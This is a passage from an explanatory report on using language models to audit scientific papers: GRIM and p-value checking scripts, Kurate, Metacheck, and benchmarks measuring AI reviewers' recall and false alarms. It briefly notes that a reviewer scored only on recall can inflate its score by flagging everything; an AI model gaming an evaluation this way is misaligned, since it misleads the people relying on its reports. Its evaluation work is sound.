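Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that tries to trace the numbers in a paper to the experiment that produced them. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, which they reported as 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. The percentage and the interval are both correct, since 78 / 85 is 91.8% and the exact method gives that interval. Checking the interval is the better test, because 85 of the 100 possible whole-number percentages pass GRIM with 85 cases, and a wrong percentage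 would probably have passed too.

The study has human labels for 256 claims and states that the program certified 23% of "all evaluated claims", but 85 certified claims out of 256 would be 33%. For 85 to be 23%, there would have to be between 362 and 377 claims. Both numbers could be right if the evaluated claims are a larger group than the labelled ones, or if the percentage is weighted to correct for how the researchers chose claims to label. A checker would have to find out what the 23% is a percentage of before reporting an error.

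## Using language models to extract the numbers and choose the test

In an automated audit, a language model usually reads the paper and ordinary code does the arithmetic. For the Kool-Aid drinkers in the pigs-can-fly spoof, the model might return this record:

- mean: "5.19"
- people: 28
- questions per person: 1
- whole-number answers: yes

The record determines which test applies. GRIM applies to whole-number answers from 28 people, and statcheck's test applies to a t-value with its degrees of freedom and a p-value.

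The code gives the same answer every time, and a person can compare the record with the paper in a few seconds. The mean is in quotation marks to keep it as text, because code that stores 3.40 as a number drops the final zero, which the GRIM test requires.

### What the model has to decide

The model first has to recognise the mean. This is easy when the paper prints "M = 5.19", but results sections also contain medians and differences between means. Tables are harder, because a cell such as "5.19 (1.34)" doesn't show whether the number in brackets is a standard deviation or a standard error.

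The model then has to find the right sample size. The spoof has 55 students, of whom 28 drank Kool-Aid and 27 drank water. The Kool-Aid mean of 5.19 is impossible for 28 people, but it passes if the model uses the water group's sample size, because 140 / 27 rounds to 5.19. The same mistake could make a correct mean fail, such as 5.21, which is possible for 28 people but not for 27.

Finally, the model has to determine whether the data were whole numbers, which many papers never state. People who "rated their mood from 1 to 7" may have pressed one of seven buttons or moved a slider that records decimals. If the score averages several questions, the model also has to find the number of questions, which is usually in the method section, often pages before the mean.

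A safety test requires similar decisions, such as whether a refusal rate is a share of prompts or of all answers from repeated runs.

### Reading p-values

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes wrote two scripts that use language models in this way, one for statcheck's test and one for GRIM. The first script cuts the paper into 500-word pieces, which overlap by eight words so that a result on the boundary stays whole. For each result, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, returns the type of test, the degrees of freedom, the test statistic, the p-value with its sign (=, < or >) and the number of tails. Code then recomputes the p-value. The script reads each paper three times and keeps the most frequent answer.

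Pleunes tested the script on 40 of the 48 hand-coded articles that statcheck's developers had used for their validity study. The other eight were left out because they had results in tables that were missing from the web versions. The hand-coded list had 869 results for the 40 articles, and the script found 805 (92.6%).

The script had clearly overlooked only 13 of the 64 missing results. Another 45 had no p-value, so there was nothing to check. Five seemed to repeat the result just before them, and one was a t-value that the human coders had calculated themselves from an F-value in the paper. Excluding these last three groups, 51 results in all, the script found 805 of 818 eligible results, or 98.4%. It also found five that the human coders had missed.

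At least one of the five apparent repeats was a separate result. The article, about choosing between a Black and a White candidate, reports χ²(1, N = 72) = 20.06 for two consecutive comparisons. Pleunes suspected a reporting error, but both values are correct. In the first comparison, 55 of 72 people chose the Black candidate, which gives 20.06 when tested against an even split. In the second, 84% chose the candidate with better grades when he or she was Black, compared with 32% when he or she was White. Those percentages fit 32 of 38 people and 11 of 34, which also gives 20.06. These counts fit the first result too, since the other 23 of the 34 chose the Black candidate, making 55 in total. Counting this result as a miss barely changes the 98.4%, but it shows that an answer key can be wrong even after someone has checked it.

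The original statcheck found 61.2% of the results, but that figure covers all 48 articles, including the eight with missing tables. Even if the new script had found nothing in those eight, it would have found 805 of 1,120 results, or 72%. The new script is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the gap between the two headline figures.

The script was also accurate on the results it found. If p = .000 counts as an error, it detected 60 of 61 errors and wrongly flagged 4 of 744 correct results. That is a recall of 98.4%, a specificity of 99.5% and a precision of 94%. If p = .000 does not count as an error, precision falls to 83%.

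In three of the four false alarms, the model had miscopied the sign before the p-value, for example as ">" instead of "<". In the fourth, it had treated a one-tailed test as two-tailed. The code caused the single miss by shortening a test statistic of 4.00 to 4.0, which made the allowance for rounding ten times too wide. Pleunes has since fixed this.

The instructions also require the model to assume "<" if the conversion to text has lost the sign before a p-value. This guess is risky because it can hide errors. Suppose a paper prints "p = .04" but the correct value is .001. The script would flag the mismatch if the equals sign were kept, but it would accept "p < .04" because .001 is less than .04.

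### Reading means

The GRIM script uses a larger model, GPT-4o, and splits the text into longer pieces of 1,000 words that overlap by 200. For each mean, the model returns the sample size and a short reason to think the data were whole numbers. Pleunes tried to make the model recognise averages over several questions, but this did not work, so the script treats every mean as an average of answers to one question.

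Pleunes ran the script on 40 articles from *Psychological Science* that Brown and Heathers had examined for their original survey. It flagged 117 means as impossible. Brown and Heathers had marked 61, and only 20 means were on both lists.

| Articles | Flagged by the script | Marked by Brown and Heathers | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with testable means and marked errors | 46 | 61 | 20 |
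| 16 with testable means but no marked errors | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 with no testable means | 13 | 0 | 0 |

If the marks are correct, the script's precision was 17% and its recall was 33%. Pleunes attributes most of the false alarms to means of non-integer data. Five articles account for 62 of the 97 flags that Brown and Heathers had not marked, and one article produced 12 of the 13 flags in the last row. One would expect this concentration if the model misjudged a whole questionnaire, because every mean from it could then fail the test.

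Of the 41 missed means, 22 were in tables, which the PDF converter often could not extract. In an article about false memories of committing a crime, for example, the script found six marked errors in one table but missed another table with eight. The script also missed eight means in ordinary text. Seven more, all in one article, passed because the model had given them the wrong sample size. The last four were percentages, which the script was not designed to test.

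Some of the instructions would cause errors even if the model followed them perfectly. They tell the model that the sample size for a t-test is the degrees of freedom plus one, which is true when there is only one group. The spoof has two groups and reports t(53), so the rule gives 54 students instead of 55, and neither number is the size of a group. For other tests, the instructions assume that all groups are the same size.

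### Why the two scripts performed so differently

A p-value is usually in the same sentence as its test statistic and degrees of freedom, so a short piece of text contains everything needed to check it. The sample size needed to check a mean may be several pages away, in text that the model reads separately. Checking a mean also requires knowing whether the answers were whole numbers, which a value like 5.19 doesn't show, whereas recomputing a p-value requires no knowledge of the raw data.

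The test sets also explain part of the difference. Pleunes excluded the articles with missing tables from the p-value test but kept means in tables in the GRIM test. If the 22 means in tables had not counted against the GRIM script, its recall could have been about 51% (20 of 39).

The answer key for GRIM was also unreliable. Brown and Heathers had no list of the means they had tested, only copies of the articles with notes in them. Brown warned Pleunes that he and Heathers had surely missed some errors and had probably marked a couple of correct means as errors, through exhaustion or because a score averaged several questions. Some of the 97 unmatched flags may therefore be real errors. But for even half of the script's flags to be right, 39 of those 97 would have to be errors that Brown and Heathers missed, which seems unlikely.

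The result is also old for this field, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Current models can read a whole article at once, which should help them match means to sample sizes but will not help when the paper doesn't specify whether the data were whole numbers.

Alignment research also relies heavily on tables, but many preprint authors upload their source files, in which the rows and columns of a table are marked. A checker that reads those files can avoid having to recover the table's structure from a PDF.

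### Kurate's results on clinical trials

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a program that grades published studies, mostly clinical trials, on criteria such as statistical power and selective reporting. Language models extract the facts and must either link each one to a passage in the text or mark it as unavailable.

To test the extraction, Vowels and Cummins compared Kurate's output with experts' labels for 60 documents that they had not used in development. Half were protocols, which set out the plan for a trial, and half were published results papers. It matched 91% of the labels in the protocols and 79% in the results papers. The table shows the main numerical items in the results papers. Kurate collects several candidate values for an item and then chooses one.

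| Item | Correct value among the candidates | Correct value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | 22 of 22 | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Sample sizes | 46 of 46 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Summary statistics | 42 of 46 | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Confidence intervals | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Percentages | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |

Kurate always included the right sample size among its candidates but did not always choose it. A trial has several numbers that could count as its sample size. In Vowels and Cummins's example, a study of blood pressure, the researchers planned for 9,250 participants and assigned 9,361 to treatments. GRIM needs the number who supplied data for the mean in question, which may be lower than either. When Kurate failed on confidence intervals and percentages, the correct value was not among the candidates, so a better way of choosing would not have helped.

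Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes, because the benchmark does not always have a single right answer. Of the 120 numerical passages in the results papers, 88 contain more than one number. The samples are also small. With only 16 percentages, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 82%.

Individual human experts did not match all of the benchmark's final labels either. They scored 0.89 across all 119 questions, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kurate scored 0.81 on the results papers, but that score covers only 15 questions, which Vowels and Cummins think may be easier than the rest.

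GRIM works only if the mean and the sample size are both correct. If its errors on summary statistics and sample sizes were independent, Kurate would get both right only about 63% of the time. Kurate does not run GRIM, and Vowels and Cummins write that detailed numbers are not central to its grades. They have not yet compared those grades with experts' judgments.

When there are signs that extraction has failed, Kurate does not treat a missing value as proof that the paper omitted it. This rule would suit any audit. Without it, a paper could lose marks because its PDF was hard to read.

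### Metacheck and INSPECT-AI

Metacheck is a free program that runs many separate checks on a paper. Its developers launched a beta version with 26 checks in June 2026 (Research Transparency Check, 2026). Scienceverse's *Modules* lists a check of p-values against test statistics but no GRIM check.

Scienceverse's program *metacheck* relies mainly on fixed rules. According to its guide, language models are optional, and the only check that benefits much from them is the one that extracts details from descriptions of power analyses, which researchers use to calculate how many participants they need.

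The guide demonstrates this kind of extraction with Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. The model extracted both numbers from a sentence about a study needing at least seven people per group for 95% power, but it also returned a t-test and a significance threshold of .05, neither of which is in the sentence. In two other answers, it named a t-test that the sentence did not mention. The sample size it returned was sometimes the number per group and sometimes the total, with nothing to show which.

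Both problems would be serious for GRIM. Code can catch many invented values by checking that each number appears in the quoted sentence. It is harder to check whether a number refers to one group or to everyone, so the record should have a separate entry for each.

Fixed rules also make mistakes. According to a list of corrections that Scienceverse published in October 2026, Metacheck had read "p = 1.8 × 10 -6" as 1.8. Since no p-value can exceed 1, a checker could have flagged the paper for an error that was made in the conversion. Metacheck had also missed results such as t(28) = −2.15 because of the type of minus sign. The developers have fixed both problems. A fix to a rule works every time, but a language model may not always follow a new instruction.

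Avoiding other misreadings requires understanding what the sentence means. In an example from the list of checks, Metacheck reports "p < .025" as an imprecise p-value, although it was the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A language model would probably get this right, because the researchers call it "our preregistered threshold" in the same sentence.

Evidence of Metacheck's accuracy is limited. Scienceverse warned users of an early version that it would raise wrong flags and miss problems "at unknown rates". In July 2026, Research Transparency Check announced that a paper on the validated checks was due later that summer. The manual, *Package 'metacheck'* (DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, 2026), describes a function that makes validation easier by comparing a check's output with known answers.

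INSPECT-AI uses a language model to help people judge whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. It follows INSPECT-SR, a framework for making that judgement. Vowels and Cummins list INSPECT-AI among related tools but give no figures for its accuracy.

### GRIM with newer models

No one appears to have published a test of a 2026 model extracting the numbers that GRIM needs. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a Springer Nature Communities article about screening studies for errors before combining their results, describes GRIM as a check that needs manual extraction.

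Repeating the experiment would be cheap. Pleunes has published the script, and running it with GPT-4o cost about five cents per article. Making a reliable answer key would take more work, because someone would have to go through the 40 articles and record every mean, including those that pass, with its sample size, number of questions and type of data. The key would show which of the model's decisions were wrong, and a few of the 97 unmatched flags might turn out to be errors nobody had noticed.

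## How many errors AI reviewers find in papers with known errors

Pleunes's scripts each looked for one kind of mistake. A language model can read a whole paper and list everything that seems wrong with it, including faults that no arithmetic test covers, such as a broken proof or a missing control group. Researchers measure how well this works by giving AI reviewers papers with known errors.

### Real errors and planted errors

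Some benchmarks use real errors, drawn from the explanations authors often give when they withdraw a paper or from readers' reports on PubPeer, the website where the statcheck reports appeared. PRISMM-Bench contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers pointed out. An audit would have to find real errors, but the descriptions of them are often vague. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on withdrawn papers and acknowledged that the withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error.

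Other researchers plant errors in sound papers, so they know exactly what is wrong and where, and can choose how hard each error is to find. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for instance, separates errors that a reader can spot within one section from errors that require comparing sections. But a planted error may leave traces that a real one wouldn't. If someone changes a 2.25 in the abstract to 2.5, the results section still contains the 2.25, whereas an author who has miscalculated will usually repeat the wrong number everywhere.

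Another language model usually scores each review by comparing it with an answer key to see whether any comment describes the known error. If the score measures only recall, a reviewer can raise its score by objecting to everything. In a 200-sentence paper with one error, a reviewer that objects to every sentence has a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.5%. Most benchmarks prevent this by requiring a description of the error, but a model that lists 40 suspected errors is still more likely to get a match than one that lists only its best three.

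Measured precision can be too low, because the benchmark counts a genuine error the model finds as a false alarm if the answer key doesn't include it.

### Low scores in 2025

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of real errors from ten fields, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They started with comments from PubPeer and 14,000 withdrawn papers. They discarded vague comments, errors that a reader could confirm only with outside data or code, and older papers that the models might have seen in training, which left 273 candidates. They then kept only errors that the papers' own authors had admitted, and checked by hand that each was visible in the PDF. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. Authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

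SPOT's answer key is therefore reliable, but its mix of errors is unusual. It includes 37 faulty equations or proofs and 27 duplicated or manipulated images, but only 18 mismatches between numbers in the text, tables and figures, and only 4 statistical errors. This makes it a poor test of the number-checking that GRIM and statcheck do.

The best of the ten models was OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). It had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, which means it found about 19 of the 91 errors but also raised roughly 300 flags that matched nothing in the answer key, or between three and four per paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1%, and several models had a recall close to zero.

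Son and colleagues counted every unmatched flag as a false alarm, because their case studies suggested that the models were very unlikely to have found other real errors. But surveys often find errors in published papers, so 6.1% is probably better treated as a minimum.

SPOT reports two figures for o3 that should be equal by its definitions but aren't. Average recall is 21.1%, but the share of known errors found in a single run, averaged over eight runs, is 18.4%. Son and colleagues may have averaged one figure by error and the other by paper. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

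Running o3 four times and pooling the results raised the share of errors found from 18.4% to 37.8%. The share would have reached 56% if every error had been equally easy to find and the runs had been independent, but o3 could not find some errors even with repeated runs. Over the four runs, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs and none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, found 44.4% of the duplicated images and almost none of the mathematical errors.

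The benchmark *FLAWS* tested newer models on errors planted in papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages so that one of the paper's main claims no longer held, then filtered out trivial changes. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Each tested model returned a ranked list of suspicious passages, and the score was the share of papers in which the error was among the top three or the top ten.

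| Model | Error in top 3 | Error in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5's score doubled when the list grew from three passages to ten, but the share of listed passages that contained the planted error fell from about 6% to 4%, assuming at most one such passage per list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written 448 of the 713 errors and still came last on the longer lists, so planting an error doesn't seem to help a model much in finding it.

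### CRED and the rise from 30% to 99%

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracks how AI reviewers performed on one benchmark as the models improved. The two University of Zurich economists needed an automated checker for their own project, in which AI wrote 1,000 papers between January and April 2026 on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much, but the economists could not trust an AI reviewer, which they call a verifier, without knowing how many errors it misses.

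They first wrote a codebook of the errors that a verifier should catch, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED). They expect to keep revising it, as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. The current results use version 0.92.

Their example of what a verifier should scrutinise is an imaginary paper that claims to have downloaded census data, used a two-way fixed effects regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with p = .02. (A two-way fixed effects regression removes lasting differences between places, and changes that affect every place at the same time.) Arithmetic helps check only the last claim. An effect of 15 points with p = .02 implies a standard error of about 6.4 points, so if a table gave a standard error of 10, the p-value should be about .13. GRIM and statcheck can't help a reader decide whether the data came from the census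 or whether the regression was the right method.

The benchmark measures recall on the kinds of errors in the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim is complete. A verifier could therefore score 100% and still miss a whole category of errors that the codebook omits.

In tests on papers with a single planted error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, roughly eighteen months before the results appeared in September 2026. By February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

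Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. They needed an expert to judge its flags, since a paper written by AI may contain real errors besides the planted one. Their results therefore don't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raised in reaching 99% recall.

Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error. If errors did not affect each other, a verifier that finds 83% of single errors would also find 83% of the errors in papers with two, and both errors in about 69% of those papers. A lower figure means one error makes the other harder to find. A model might, for example, focus on the first serious problem it finds and check the rest of the paper less carefully. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings) on single errors but only 18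 on pairs, and the 18 do not include all the newest models.

This matters for an audit because errors often occur together. Van der Zee and colleagues found about 150 inconsistencies in the four pizza papers. Auditors most want to catch careless papers like these, and the single-error score may overstate the share of their errors a verifier would report. Still, finding one of several errors may be enough to make a person look more closely.

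The verifiers' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, flags rated 90% certain would be right about 90% of the time, and a person could skip the papers on which the model was sure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that the scores are not calibrated well enough for this. Son and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in 2025 models.

Costs fell even faster than the number of missed errors. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of several models, most with downloadable weights, were very good value. Three models that each find half of the errors would together find 87.5% if their misses were independent. The repeated runs on SPOT suggest that misses overlap, at least between runs of the same model, so the real gain would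 probably be smaller. The combined list would also include the false alarms of all three models.

### Two older models and 145 planted errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower recall with two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, whose deadline fell after both models' training data ended. The contradicting evidence was left in the papers so that a careful reader could detect every error.

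With ordinary instructions to review the paper, the models found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the descriptions of figures against the images. The next table shows how often each model found some types of error under the ordinary instructions, first from the text alone and then with the figures included.

| Type of error | Pixtral, text | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text | Qwen, with figures |
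|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value or claim of significance | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with Pleunes's scripts, errors within a single sentence were apparently easier to find than those that require comparing distant passages. Alharbi's example of a p-value error is the claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". A contradictory number might be a speed-up reported as 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results. Statcheck would have missed both because neither comes with a test statistic.

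Pixtral's lead over Qwen is harder to interpret because Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and then judged which reviews had found the errors, which may have given it an advantage. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them (95.8% for Qwen's reviews and 89.7% for Pixtral's). Those percentages are only possible if Alharbi agreed with 23 of 24 judgments for Qwen and 35 of 39 for Pixtral, even though Alharbi describes the sample as balanced between the two models. The agreement is still high enough that judging errors are unlikely to explain the low overall scores.

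Both models also gave high scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Each model's average for these papers was at least 7 out of 10, while the humans' average was 3.4. About half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received. An auditor would have to discard these comments to find the useful ones.

### Claude and GPT compared with human reviewers

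News reports in autumn 2026 described a much better result on medical papers. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reported that Claude and GPT models had easily outperformed human reviewers. The underlying study is a preprint that a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted on medRxiv in October.

A research team reused a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial reports without being told that the reports contained planted errors, such as a faulty method of assigning patients to groups. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. The team gave the same task to 15 language models, which found between 53% and 96%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. According to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%, and the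 models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

Models might do well on the old papers because their training data included discussions of those papers. The team therefore added trials published in 2026, with the same 14 kinds of error. Geekweek Interia reports that Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in the newer papers. Гоменюк also gives 99% as the model's best result but says it is the rate for serious errors. If Geekweek Interia's account is right, memorised answers cannot explain the high scores.

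The human figure is consistent with an experiment cited in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine serious errors and nearly a quarter found one at most. But the human figure may understate what people can do. Journal reviewers advise an editor, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. A fairer comparison would ask people to find every error and pay them for their time. They would probably find more than 27% of the errors, although reaching 96% would be difficult.

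The scoring may also be a weakness, because two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews and another Anthropic model came first. The judging was blind to authorship and used a fixed answer key, which leaves limited room for favouritism. The 96% figure is a recall rate, so it does not measure how many of the models' other complaints were wrong.

Other comparisons between AI and human reviewers use papers without known errors and rate the reviews instead. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better by every measure they could construct, even against reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. They also cite a study of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open* that found human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. These ratings do not measure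 recall, because a detailed and helpful review can still miss the error that invalidates the paper. AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers, which is consistent with the title of Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

### Why the scores range from almost nothing to 99%

Much of the spread is due to the age of the models. CRED is the best evidence, because recall rose from about 30% to 99% on the same benchmark. The low scores on SPOT and FLAWS are for models that are now at least a year old, and Alharbi's two models were already weak when Son and colleagues tested models in 2025. Alharbi's 12% is therefore a poor predictor of what a current model would find.

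The instructions also affect how many errors a reviewer finds. Alharbi nearly doubled recall with the same model by asking it to verify details. Xi and colleagues describe a similar result from 2023, in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors. An audit should therefore ask explicitly for errors.

The share of errors found probably also depends on whether the errors are planted or real, but the evidence for this is thinner. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was tested in both SPOT and Alharbi's study, which allows a rough comparison. The SPOT results below cover the 48 errors that do not depend on a figure.

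| Errors and instructions | Recall, text only | Recall, with figures |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, asked to find errors (SPOT) | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Planted errors, ordinary review (Alharbi) | 11% | 6% |
| Planted errors, asked to verify (Alharbi) | 22% | 16% |

In both studies the model was asked to look for errors, and it did several times better on planted errors than on real ones. This fits the idea that planted errors are easier to find because they leave a contradiction in the paper, but the papers tested also differ. SPOT includes many flawed proofs, which would be hard for this model whether the flaws were planted or real.

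Adding figures lowered Qwen's recall in every row, even for errors that a reader could find without them. On the same 48 errors, o3 scored 25.7% without figures and 34.6% with them, whereas GPT-4.1 fell from 8.4% to 0.5%. Perhaps the images distract weaker models from the text. Neither of Alharbi's models reliably checked a claim that only the image contradicted.

The scores of 96% and 99% are for planted errors, and SPOT's results on real errors are from May 2025. These studies therefore can't show how much of the gap between 21% and 99% comes from better models and how much from easier errors. Running a current model on SPOT would help, but its papers date from around 2024, so the retraction notices and PubPeer comments that reveal the errors may now be in the training data. A better test would use papers that authors withdrew after the model's training ended and, as SPOT requires, would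 include only errors the authors have admitted.

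## False alarms and the cost of checking when thousands of papers are screened

A checker that finds nearly every planted error can still swamp an auditor with false alarms if most of the papers it screens are sound. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 papers, of which 2% have a serious fault, and the checker has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

- 200 papers have a serious fault, and the checker flags 180 of them.
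- 9,800 papers are sound, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of them, or 490.
- Of the 670 flagged papers, 180 have a serious fault, so precision is 27%.

Raising recall to 99%, the best that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured, would increase precision only to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99%, with recall unchanged, would increase precision to 65% by reducing false alarms from 490 to 98. If 20% of the papers had a serious fault, the original checker's precision would be 82%. Nobody knows how common serious faults are in alignment research, so a precision measured in another field may not apply.

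A second check of the flagged papers helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent checker with the same recall and specificity would keep 162 of the 180 real faults and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, for a precision of 87%. Rerunning the same model on the same badly converted PDFs would probably repeat many of the false alarms.

### Fifty checks on one paper

An audit runs many checks on each paper, and any of them can raise a false alarm. Suppose a sound paper goes through 50 independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probability that it passes all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of sound papers receive at least one false flag. Among 9,800 sound papers, that is nearly 3,900. To keep that share to 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

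In practice the checks are not independent. If a program misreads one sample size, every mean for that group may fail GRIM. When false flags cluster like this, fewer sound papers receive any, but the average is still half a false flag per paper. The auditor saves some work because flags with a common cause need only one investigation.

An audit should also report how many checks it ran on each paper. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 200 checks of a sound paper would produce two flags on average, but two flags from five checks deserve a closer look.

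### A scan of 2,500 machine-learning papers

These calculations assume error rates that are hard to measure. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, a November 2026 benchmark with 100 planted errors, reports recall but not precision, because measuring precision would require experts to verify each flag. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) verified a sample of flags.

Researchers built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers, chosen at random from two leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR and NeurIPS) and the journal TMLR. It looks only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. One GPT-5 model lists the suspected mistakes. A second removes those it classifies as false alarms and marks those that might be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

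The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper, and 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%) had at least one. Whether a paper was flagged therefore doesn't help in choosing which papers to read. The "substantive" label is more selective, since only about 27% of the papers had a flag labeled that way.

To measure precision, the team took 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag and examined all 316 flags in them.

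| Verdict | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real and substantive | 86 | 27% |
| Real but minor | 177 | 56% |
| False alarm | 53 | 17% |

The precision is therefore 83% if every real mistake counts and 27% if only substantive ones do. In one paper, a minor mistake is that the text gives 500 optimisation steps and a table gives 1,000, which matters only to someone trying to repeat the experiment. In another, a substantive mistake is an invalid step in a proof, which undermines three of the four main theoretical results.

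An auditor who wanted only the serious mistakes might read just the flags that the checker labelled substantive. The checker gave that label to 76 of the 263 real mistakes, and the human reviewers agreed on 62 of them. They also considered 24 mistakes substantive that the checker had treated as minor. The share of labelled flags that were real and substantive was between 48%, if all 53 false alarms also carried the label, and 82%, if none did. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another about severity too, so Bianchi and colleagues advise caution with the exact counts.

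The overall precision of 83% may be slightly too high, because the people who judged the flags also built the checker and could read its explanations. The 60 papers were also not typical, since about three quarters of the scanned papers had no potentially substantive flag. If precision were 83% across the whole scan, nearly 2,000 of the roughly 11,650 flags would be false.

Many of the false alarms began with a misreading. In one case, the conversion from PDF to text dropped a square root, so a correct formula looked wrong. In another, the checker misread the indentation in a block of pseudocode and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". It also flagged a paper for using the letter Z for a set of probabilities, perhaps because Z usually means something else in other papers, even though this paper defined it clearly. Bianchi and colleagues found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from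 the checker's explanation, which is a good reason to include an explanation with every flag.

The checker also missed 40% of the 90 errors that the team had planted in its own papers. If real mistakes are as easy to find as the planted ones and 83% of the flags are right, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes.

The checker proposed correct fixes for 157 of the 240 confirmed mistakes the team tried it on, or 65.4%. The study's abstract gives the figure as 75.8% of the mistakes the checker identifies, which is wrong because it divides by the 207 fixes the checker proposed instead of the 240 mistakes.

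Scanning a paper cost less than $0.50, so the whole scan cost under $1,250. Checking the flags would cost far more. If an expert needs 15 minutes per flag, checking all 11,650 would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

### "Clear errors" in most articles

A checker can also flag nearly everything without being right very often. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave about 34,000 articles from eight journals to three models with downloadable weights. In a follow-up test, the models had to report whether each article contained "clear errors" in its research methods, leaving out any they were unsure about.

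Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed clear errors in 97% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B the range was 58% to 95%, and for DeepSeek R1 70B it was 58% to 86% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. (Thelwall's text puts GPT-OSS above 90% in six journals, but the table shows only five.)

The results depended more on the model than on the journal. In *Humanities*, GPT-OSS flagged 58% of the articles as having clear errors, and Gemma flagged 97%. If the 42% that GPT-OSS did not flag had no clear errors, Gemma was wrong about nearly all of them.

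Thelwall checked some of the errors claimed in 30 articles. Some claims were wrong, and others were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Only two seemed like plausible serious errors, and both were too complex to be sure about. The check was informal, so it doesn't measure precision, but the result is much worse than that of Bianchi and colleagues, even though both studies reported errors in most papers. Thelwall's models were weaker and had to judge research methods, on which experts often disagree, rather than formulas and tables. The wording of the question may also have led the models to answer yes, since it went on to ask for a description of the errors and a quotation. Bianchi and colleagues also used a second model to remove doubtful flags.

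### Newer models in astrophysics, mathematics and chemistry

Better models still raise false alarms. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X said that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to find nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers. This is the model that found 96% of the planted errors in the old clinical trial reports. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the project screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. The 872 "major errors" came from a closer look at 659 papers.

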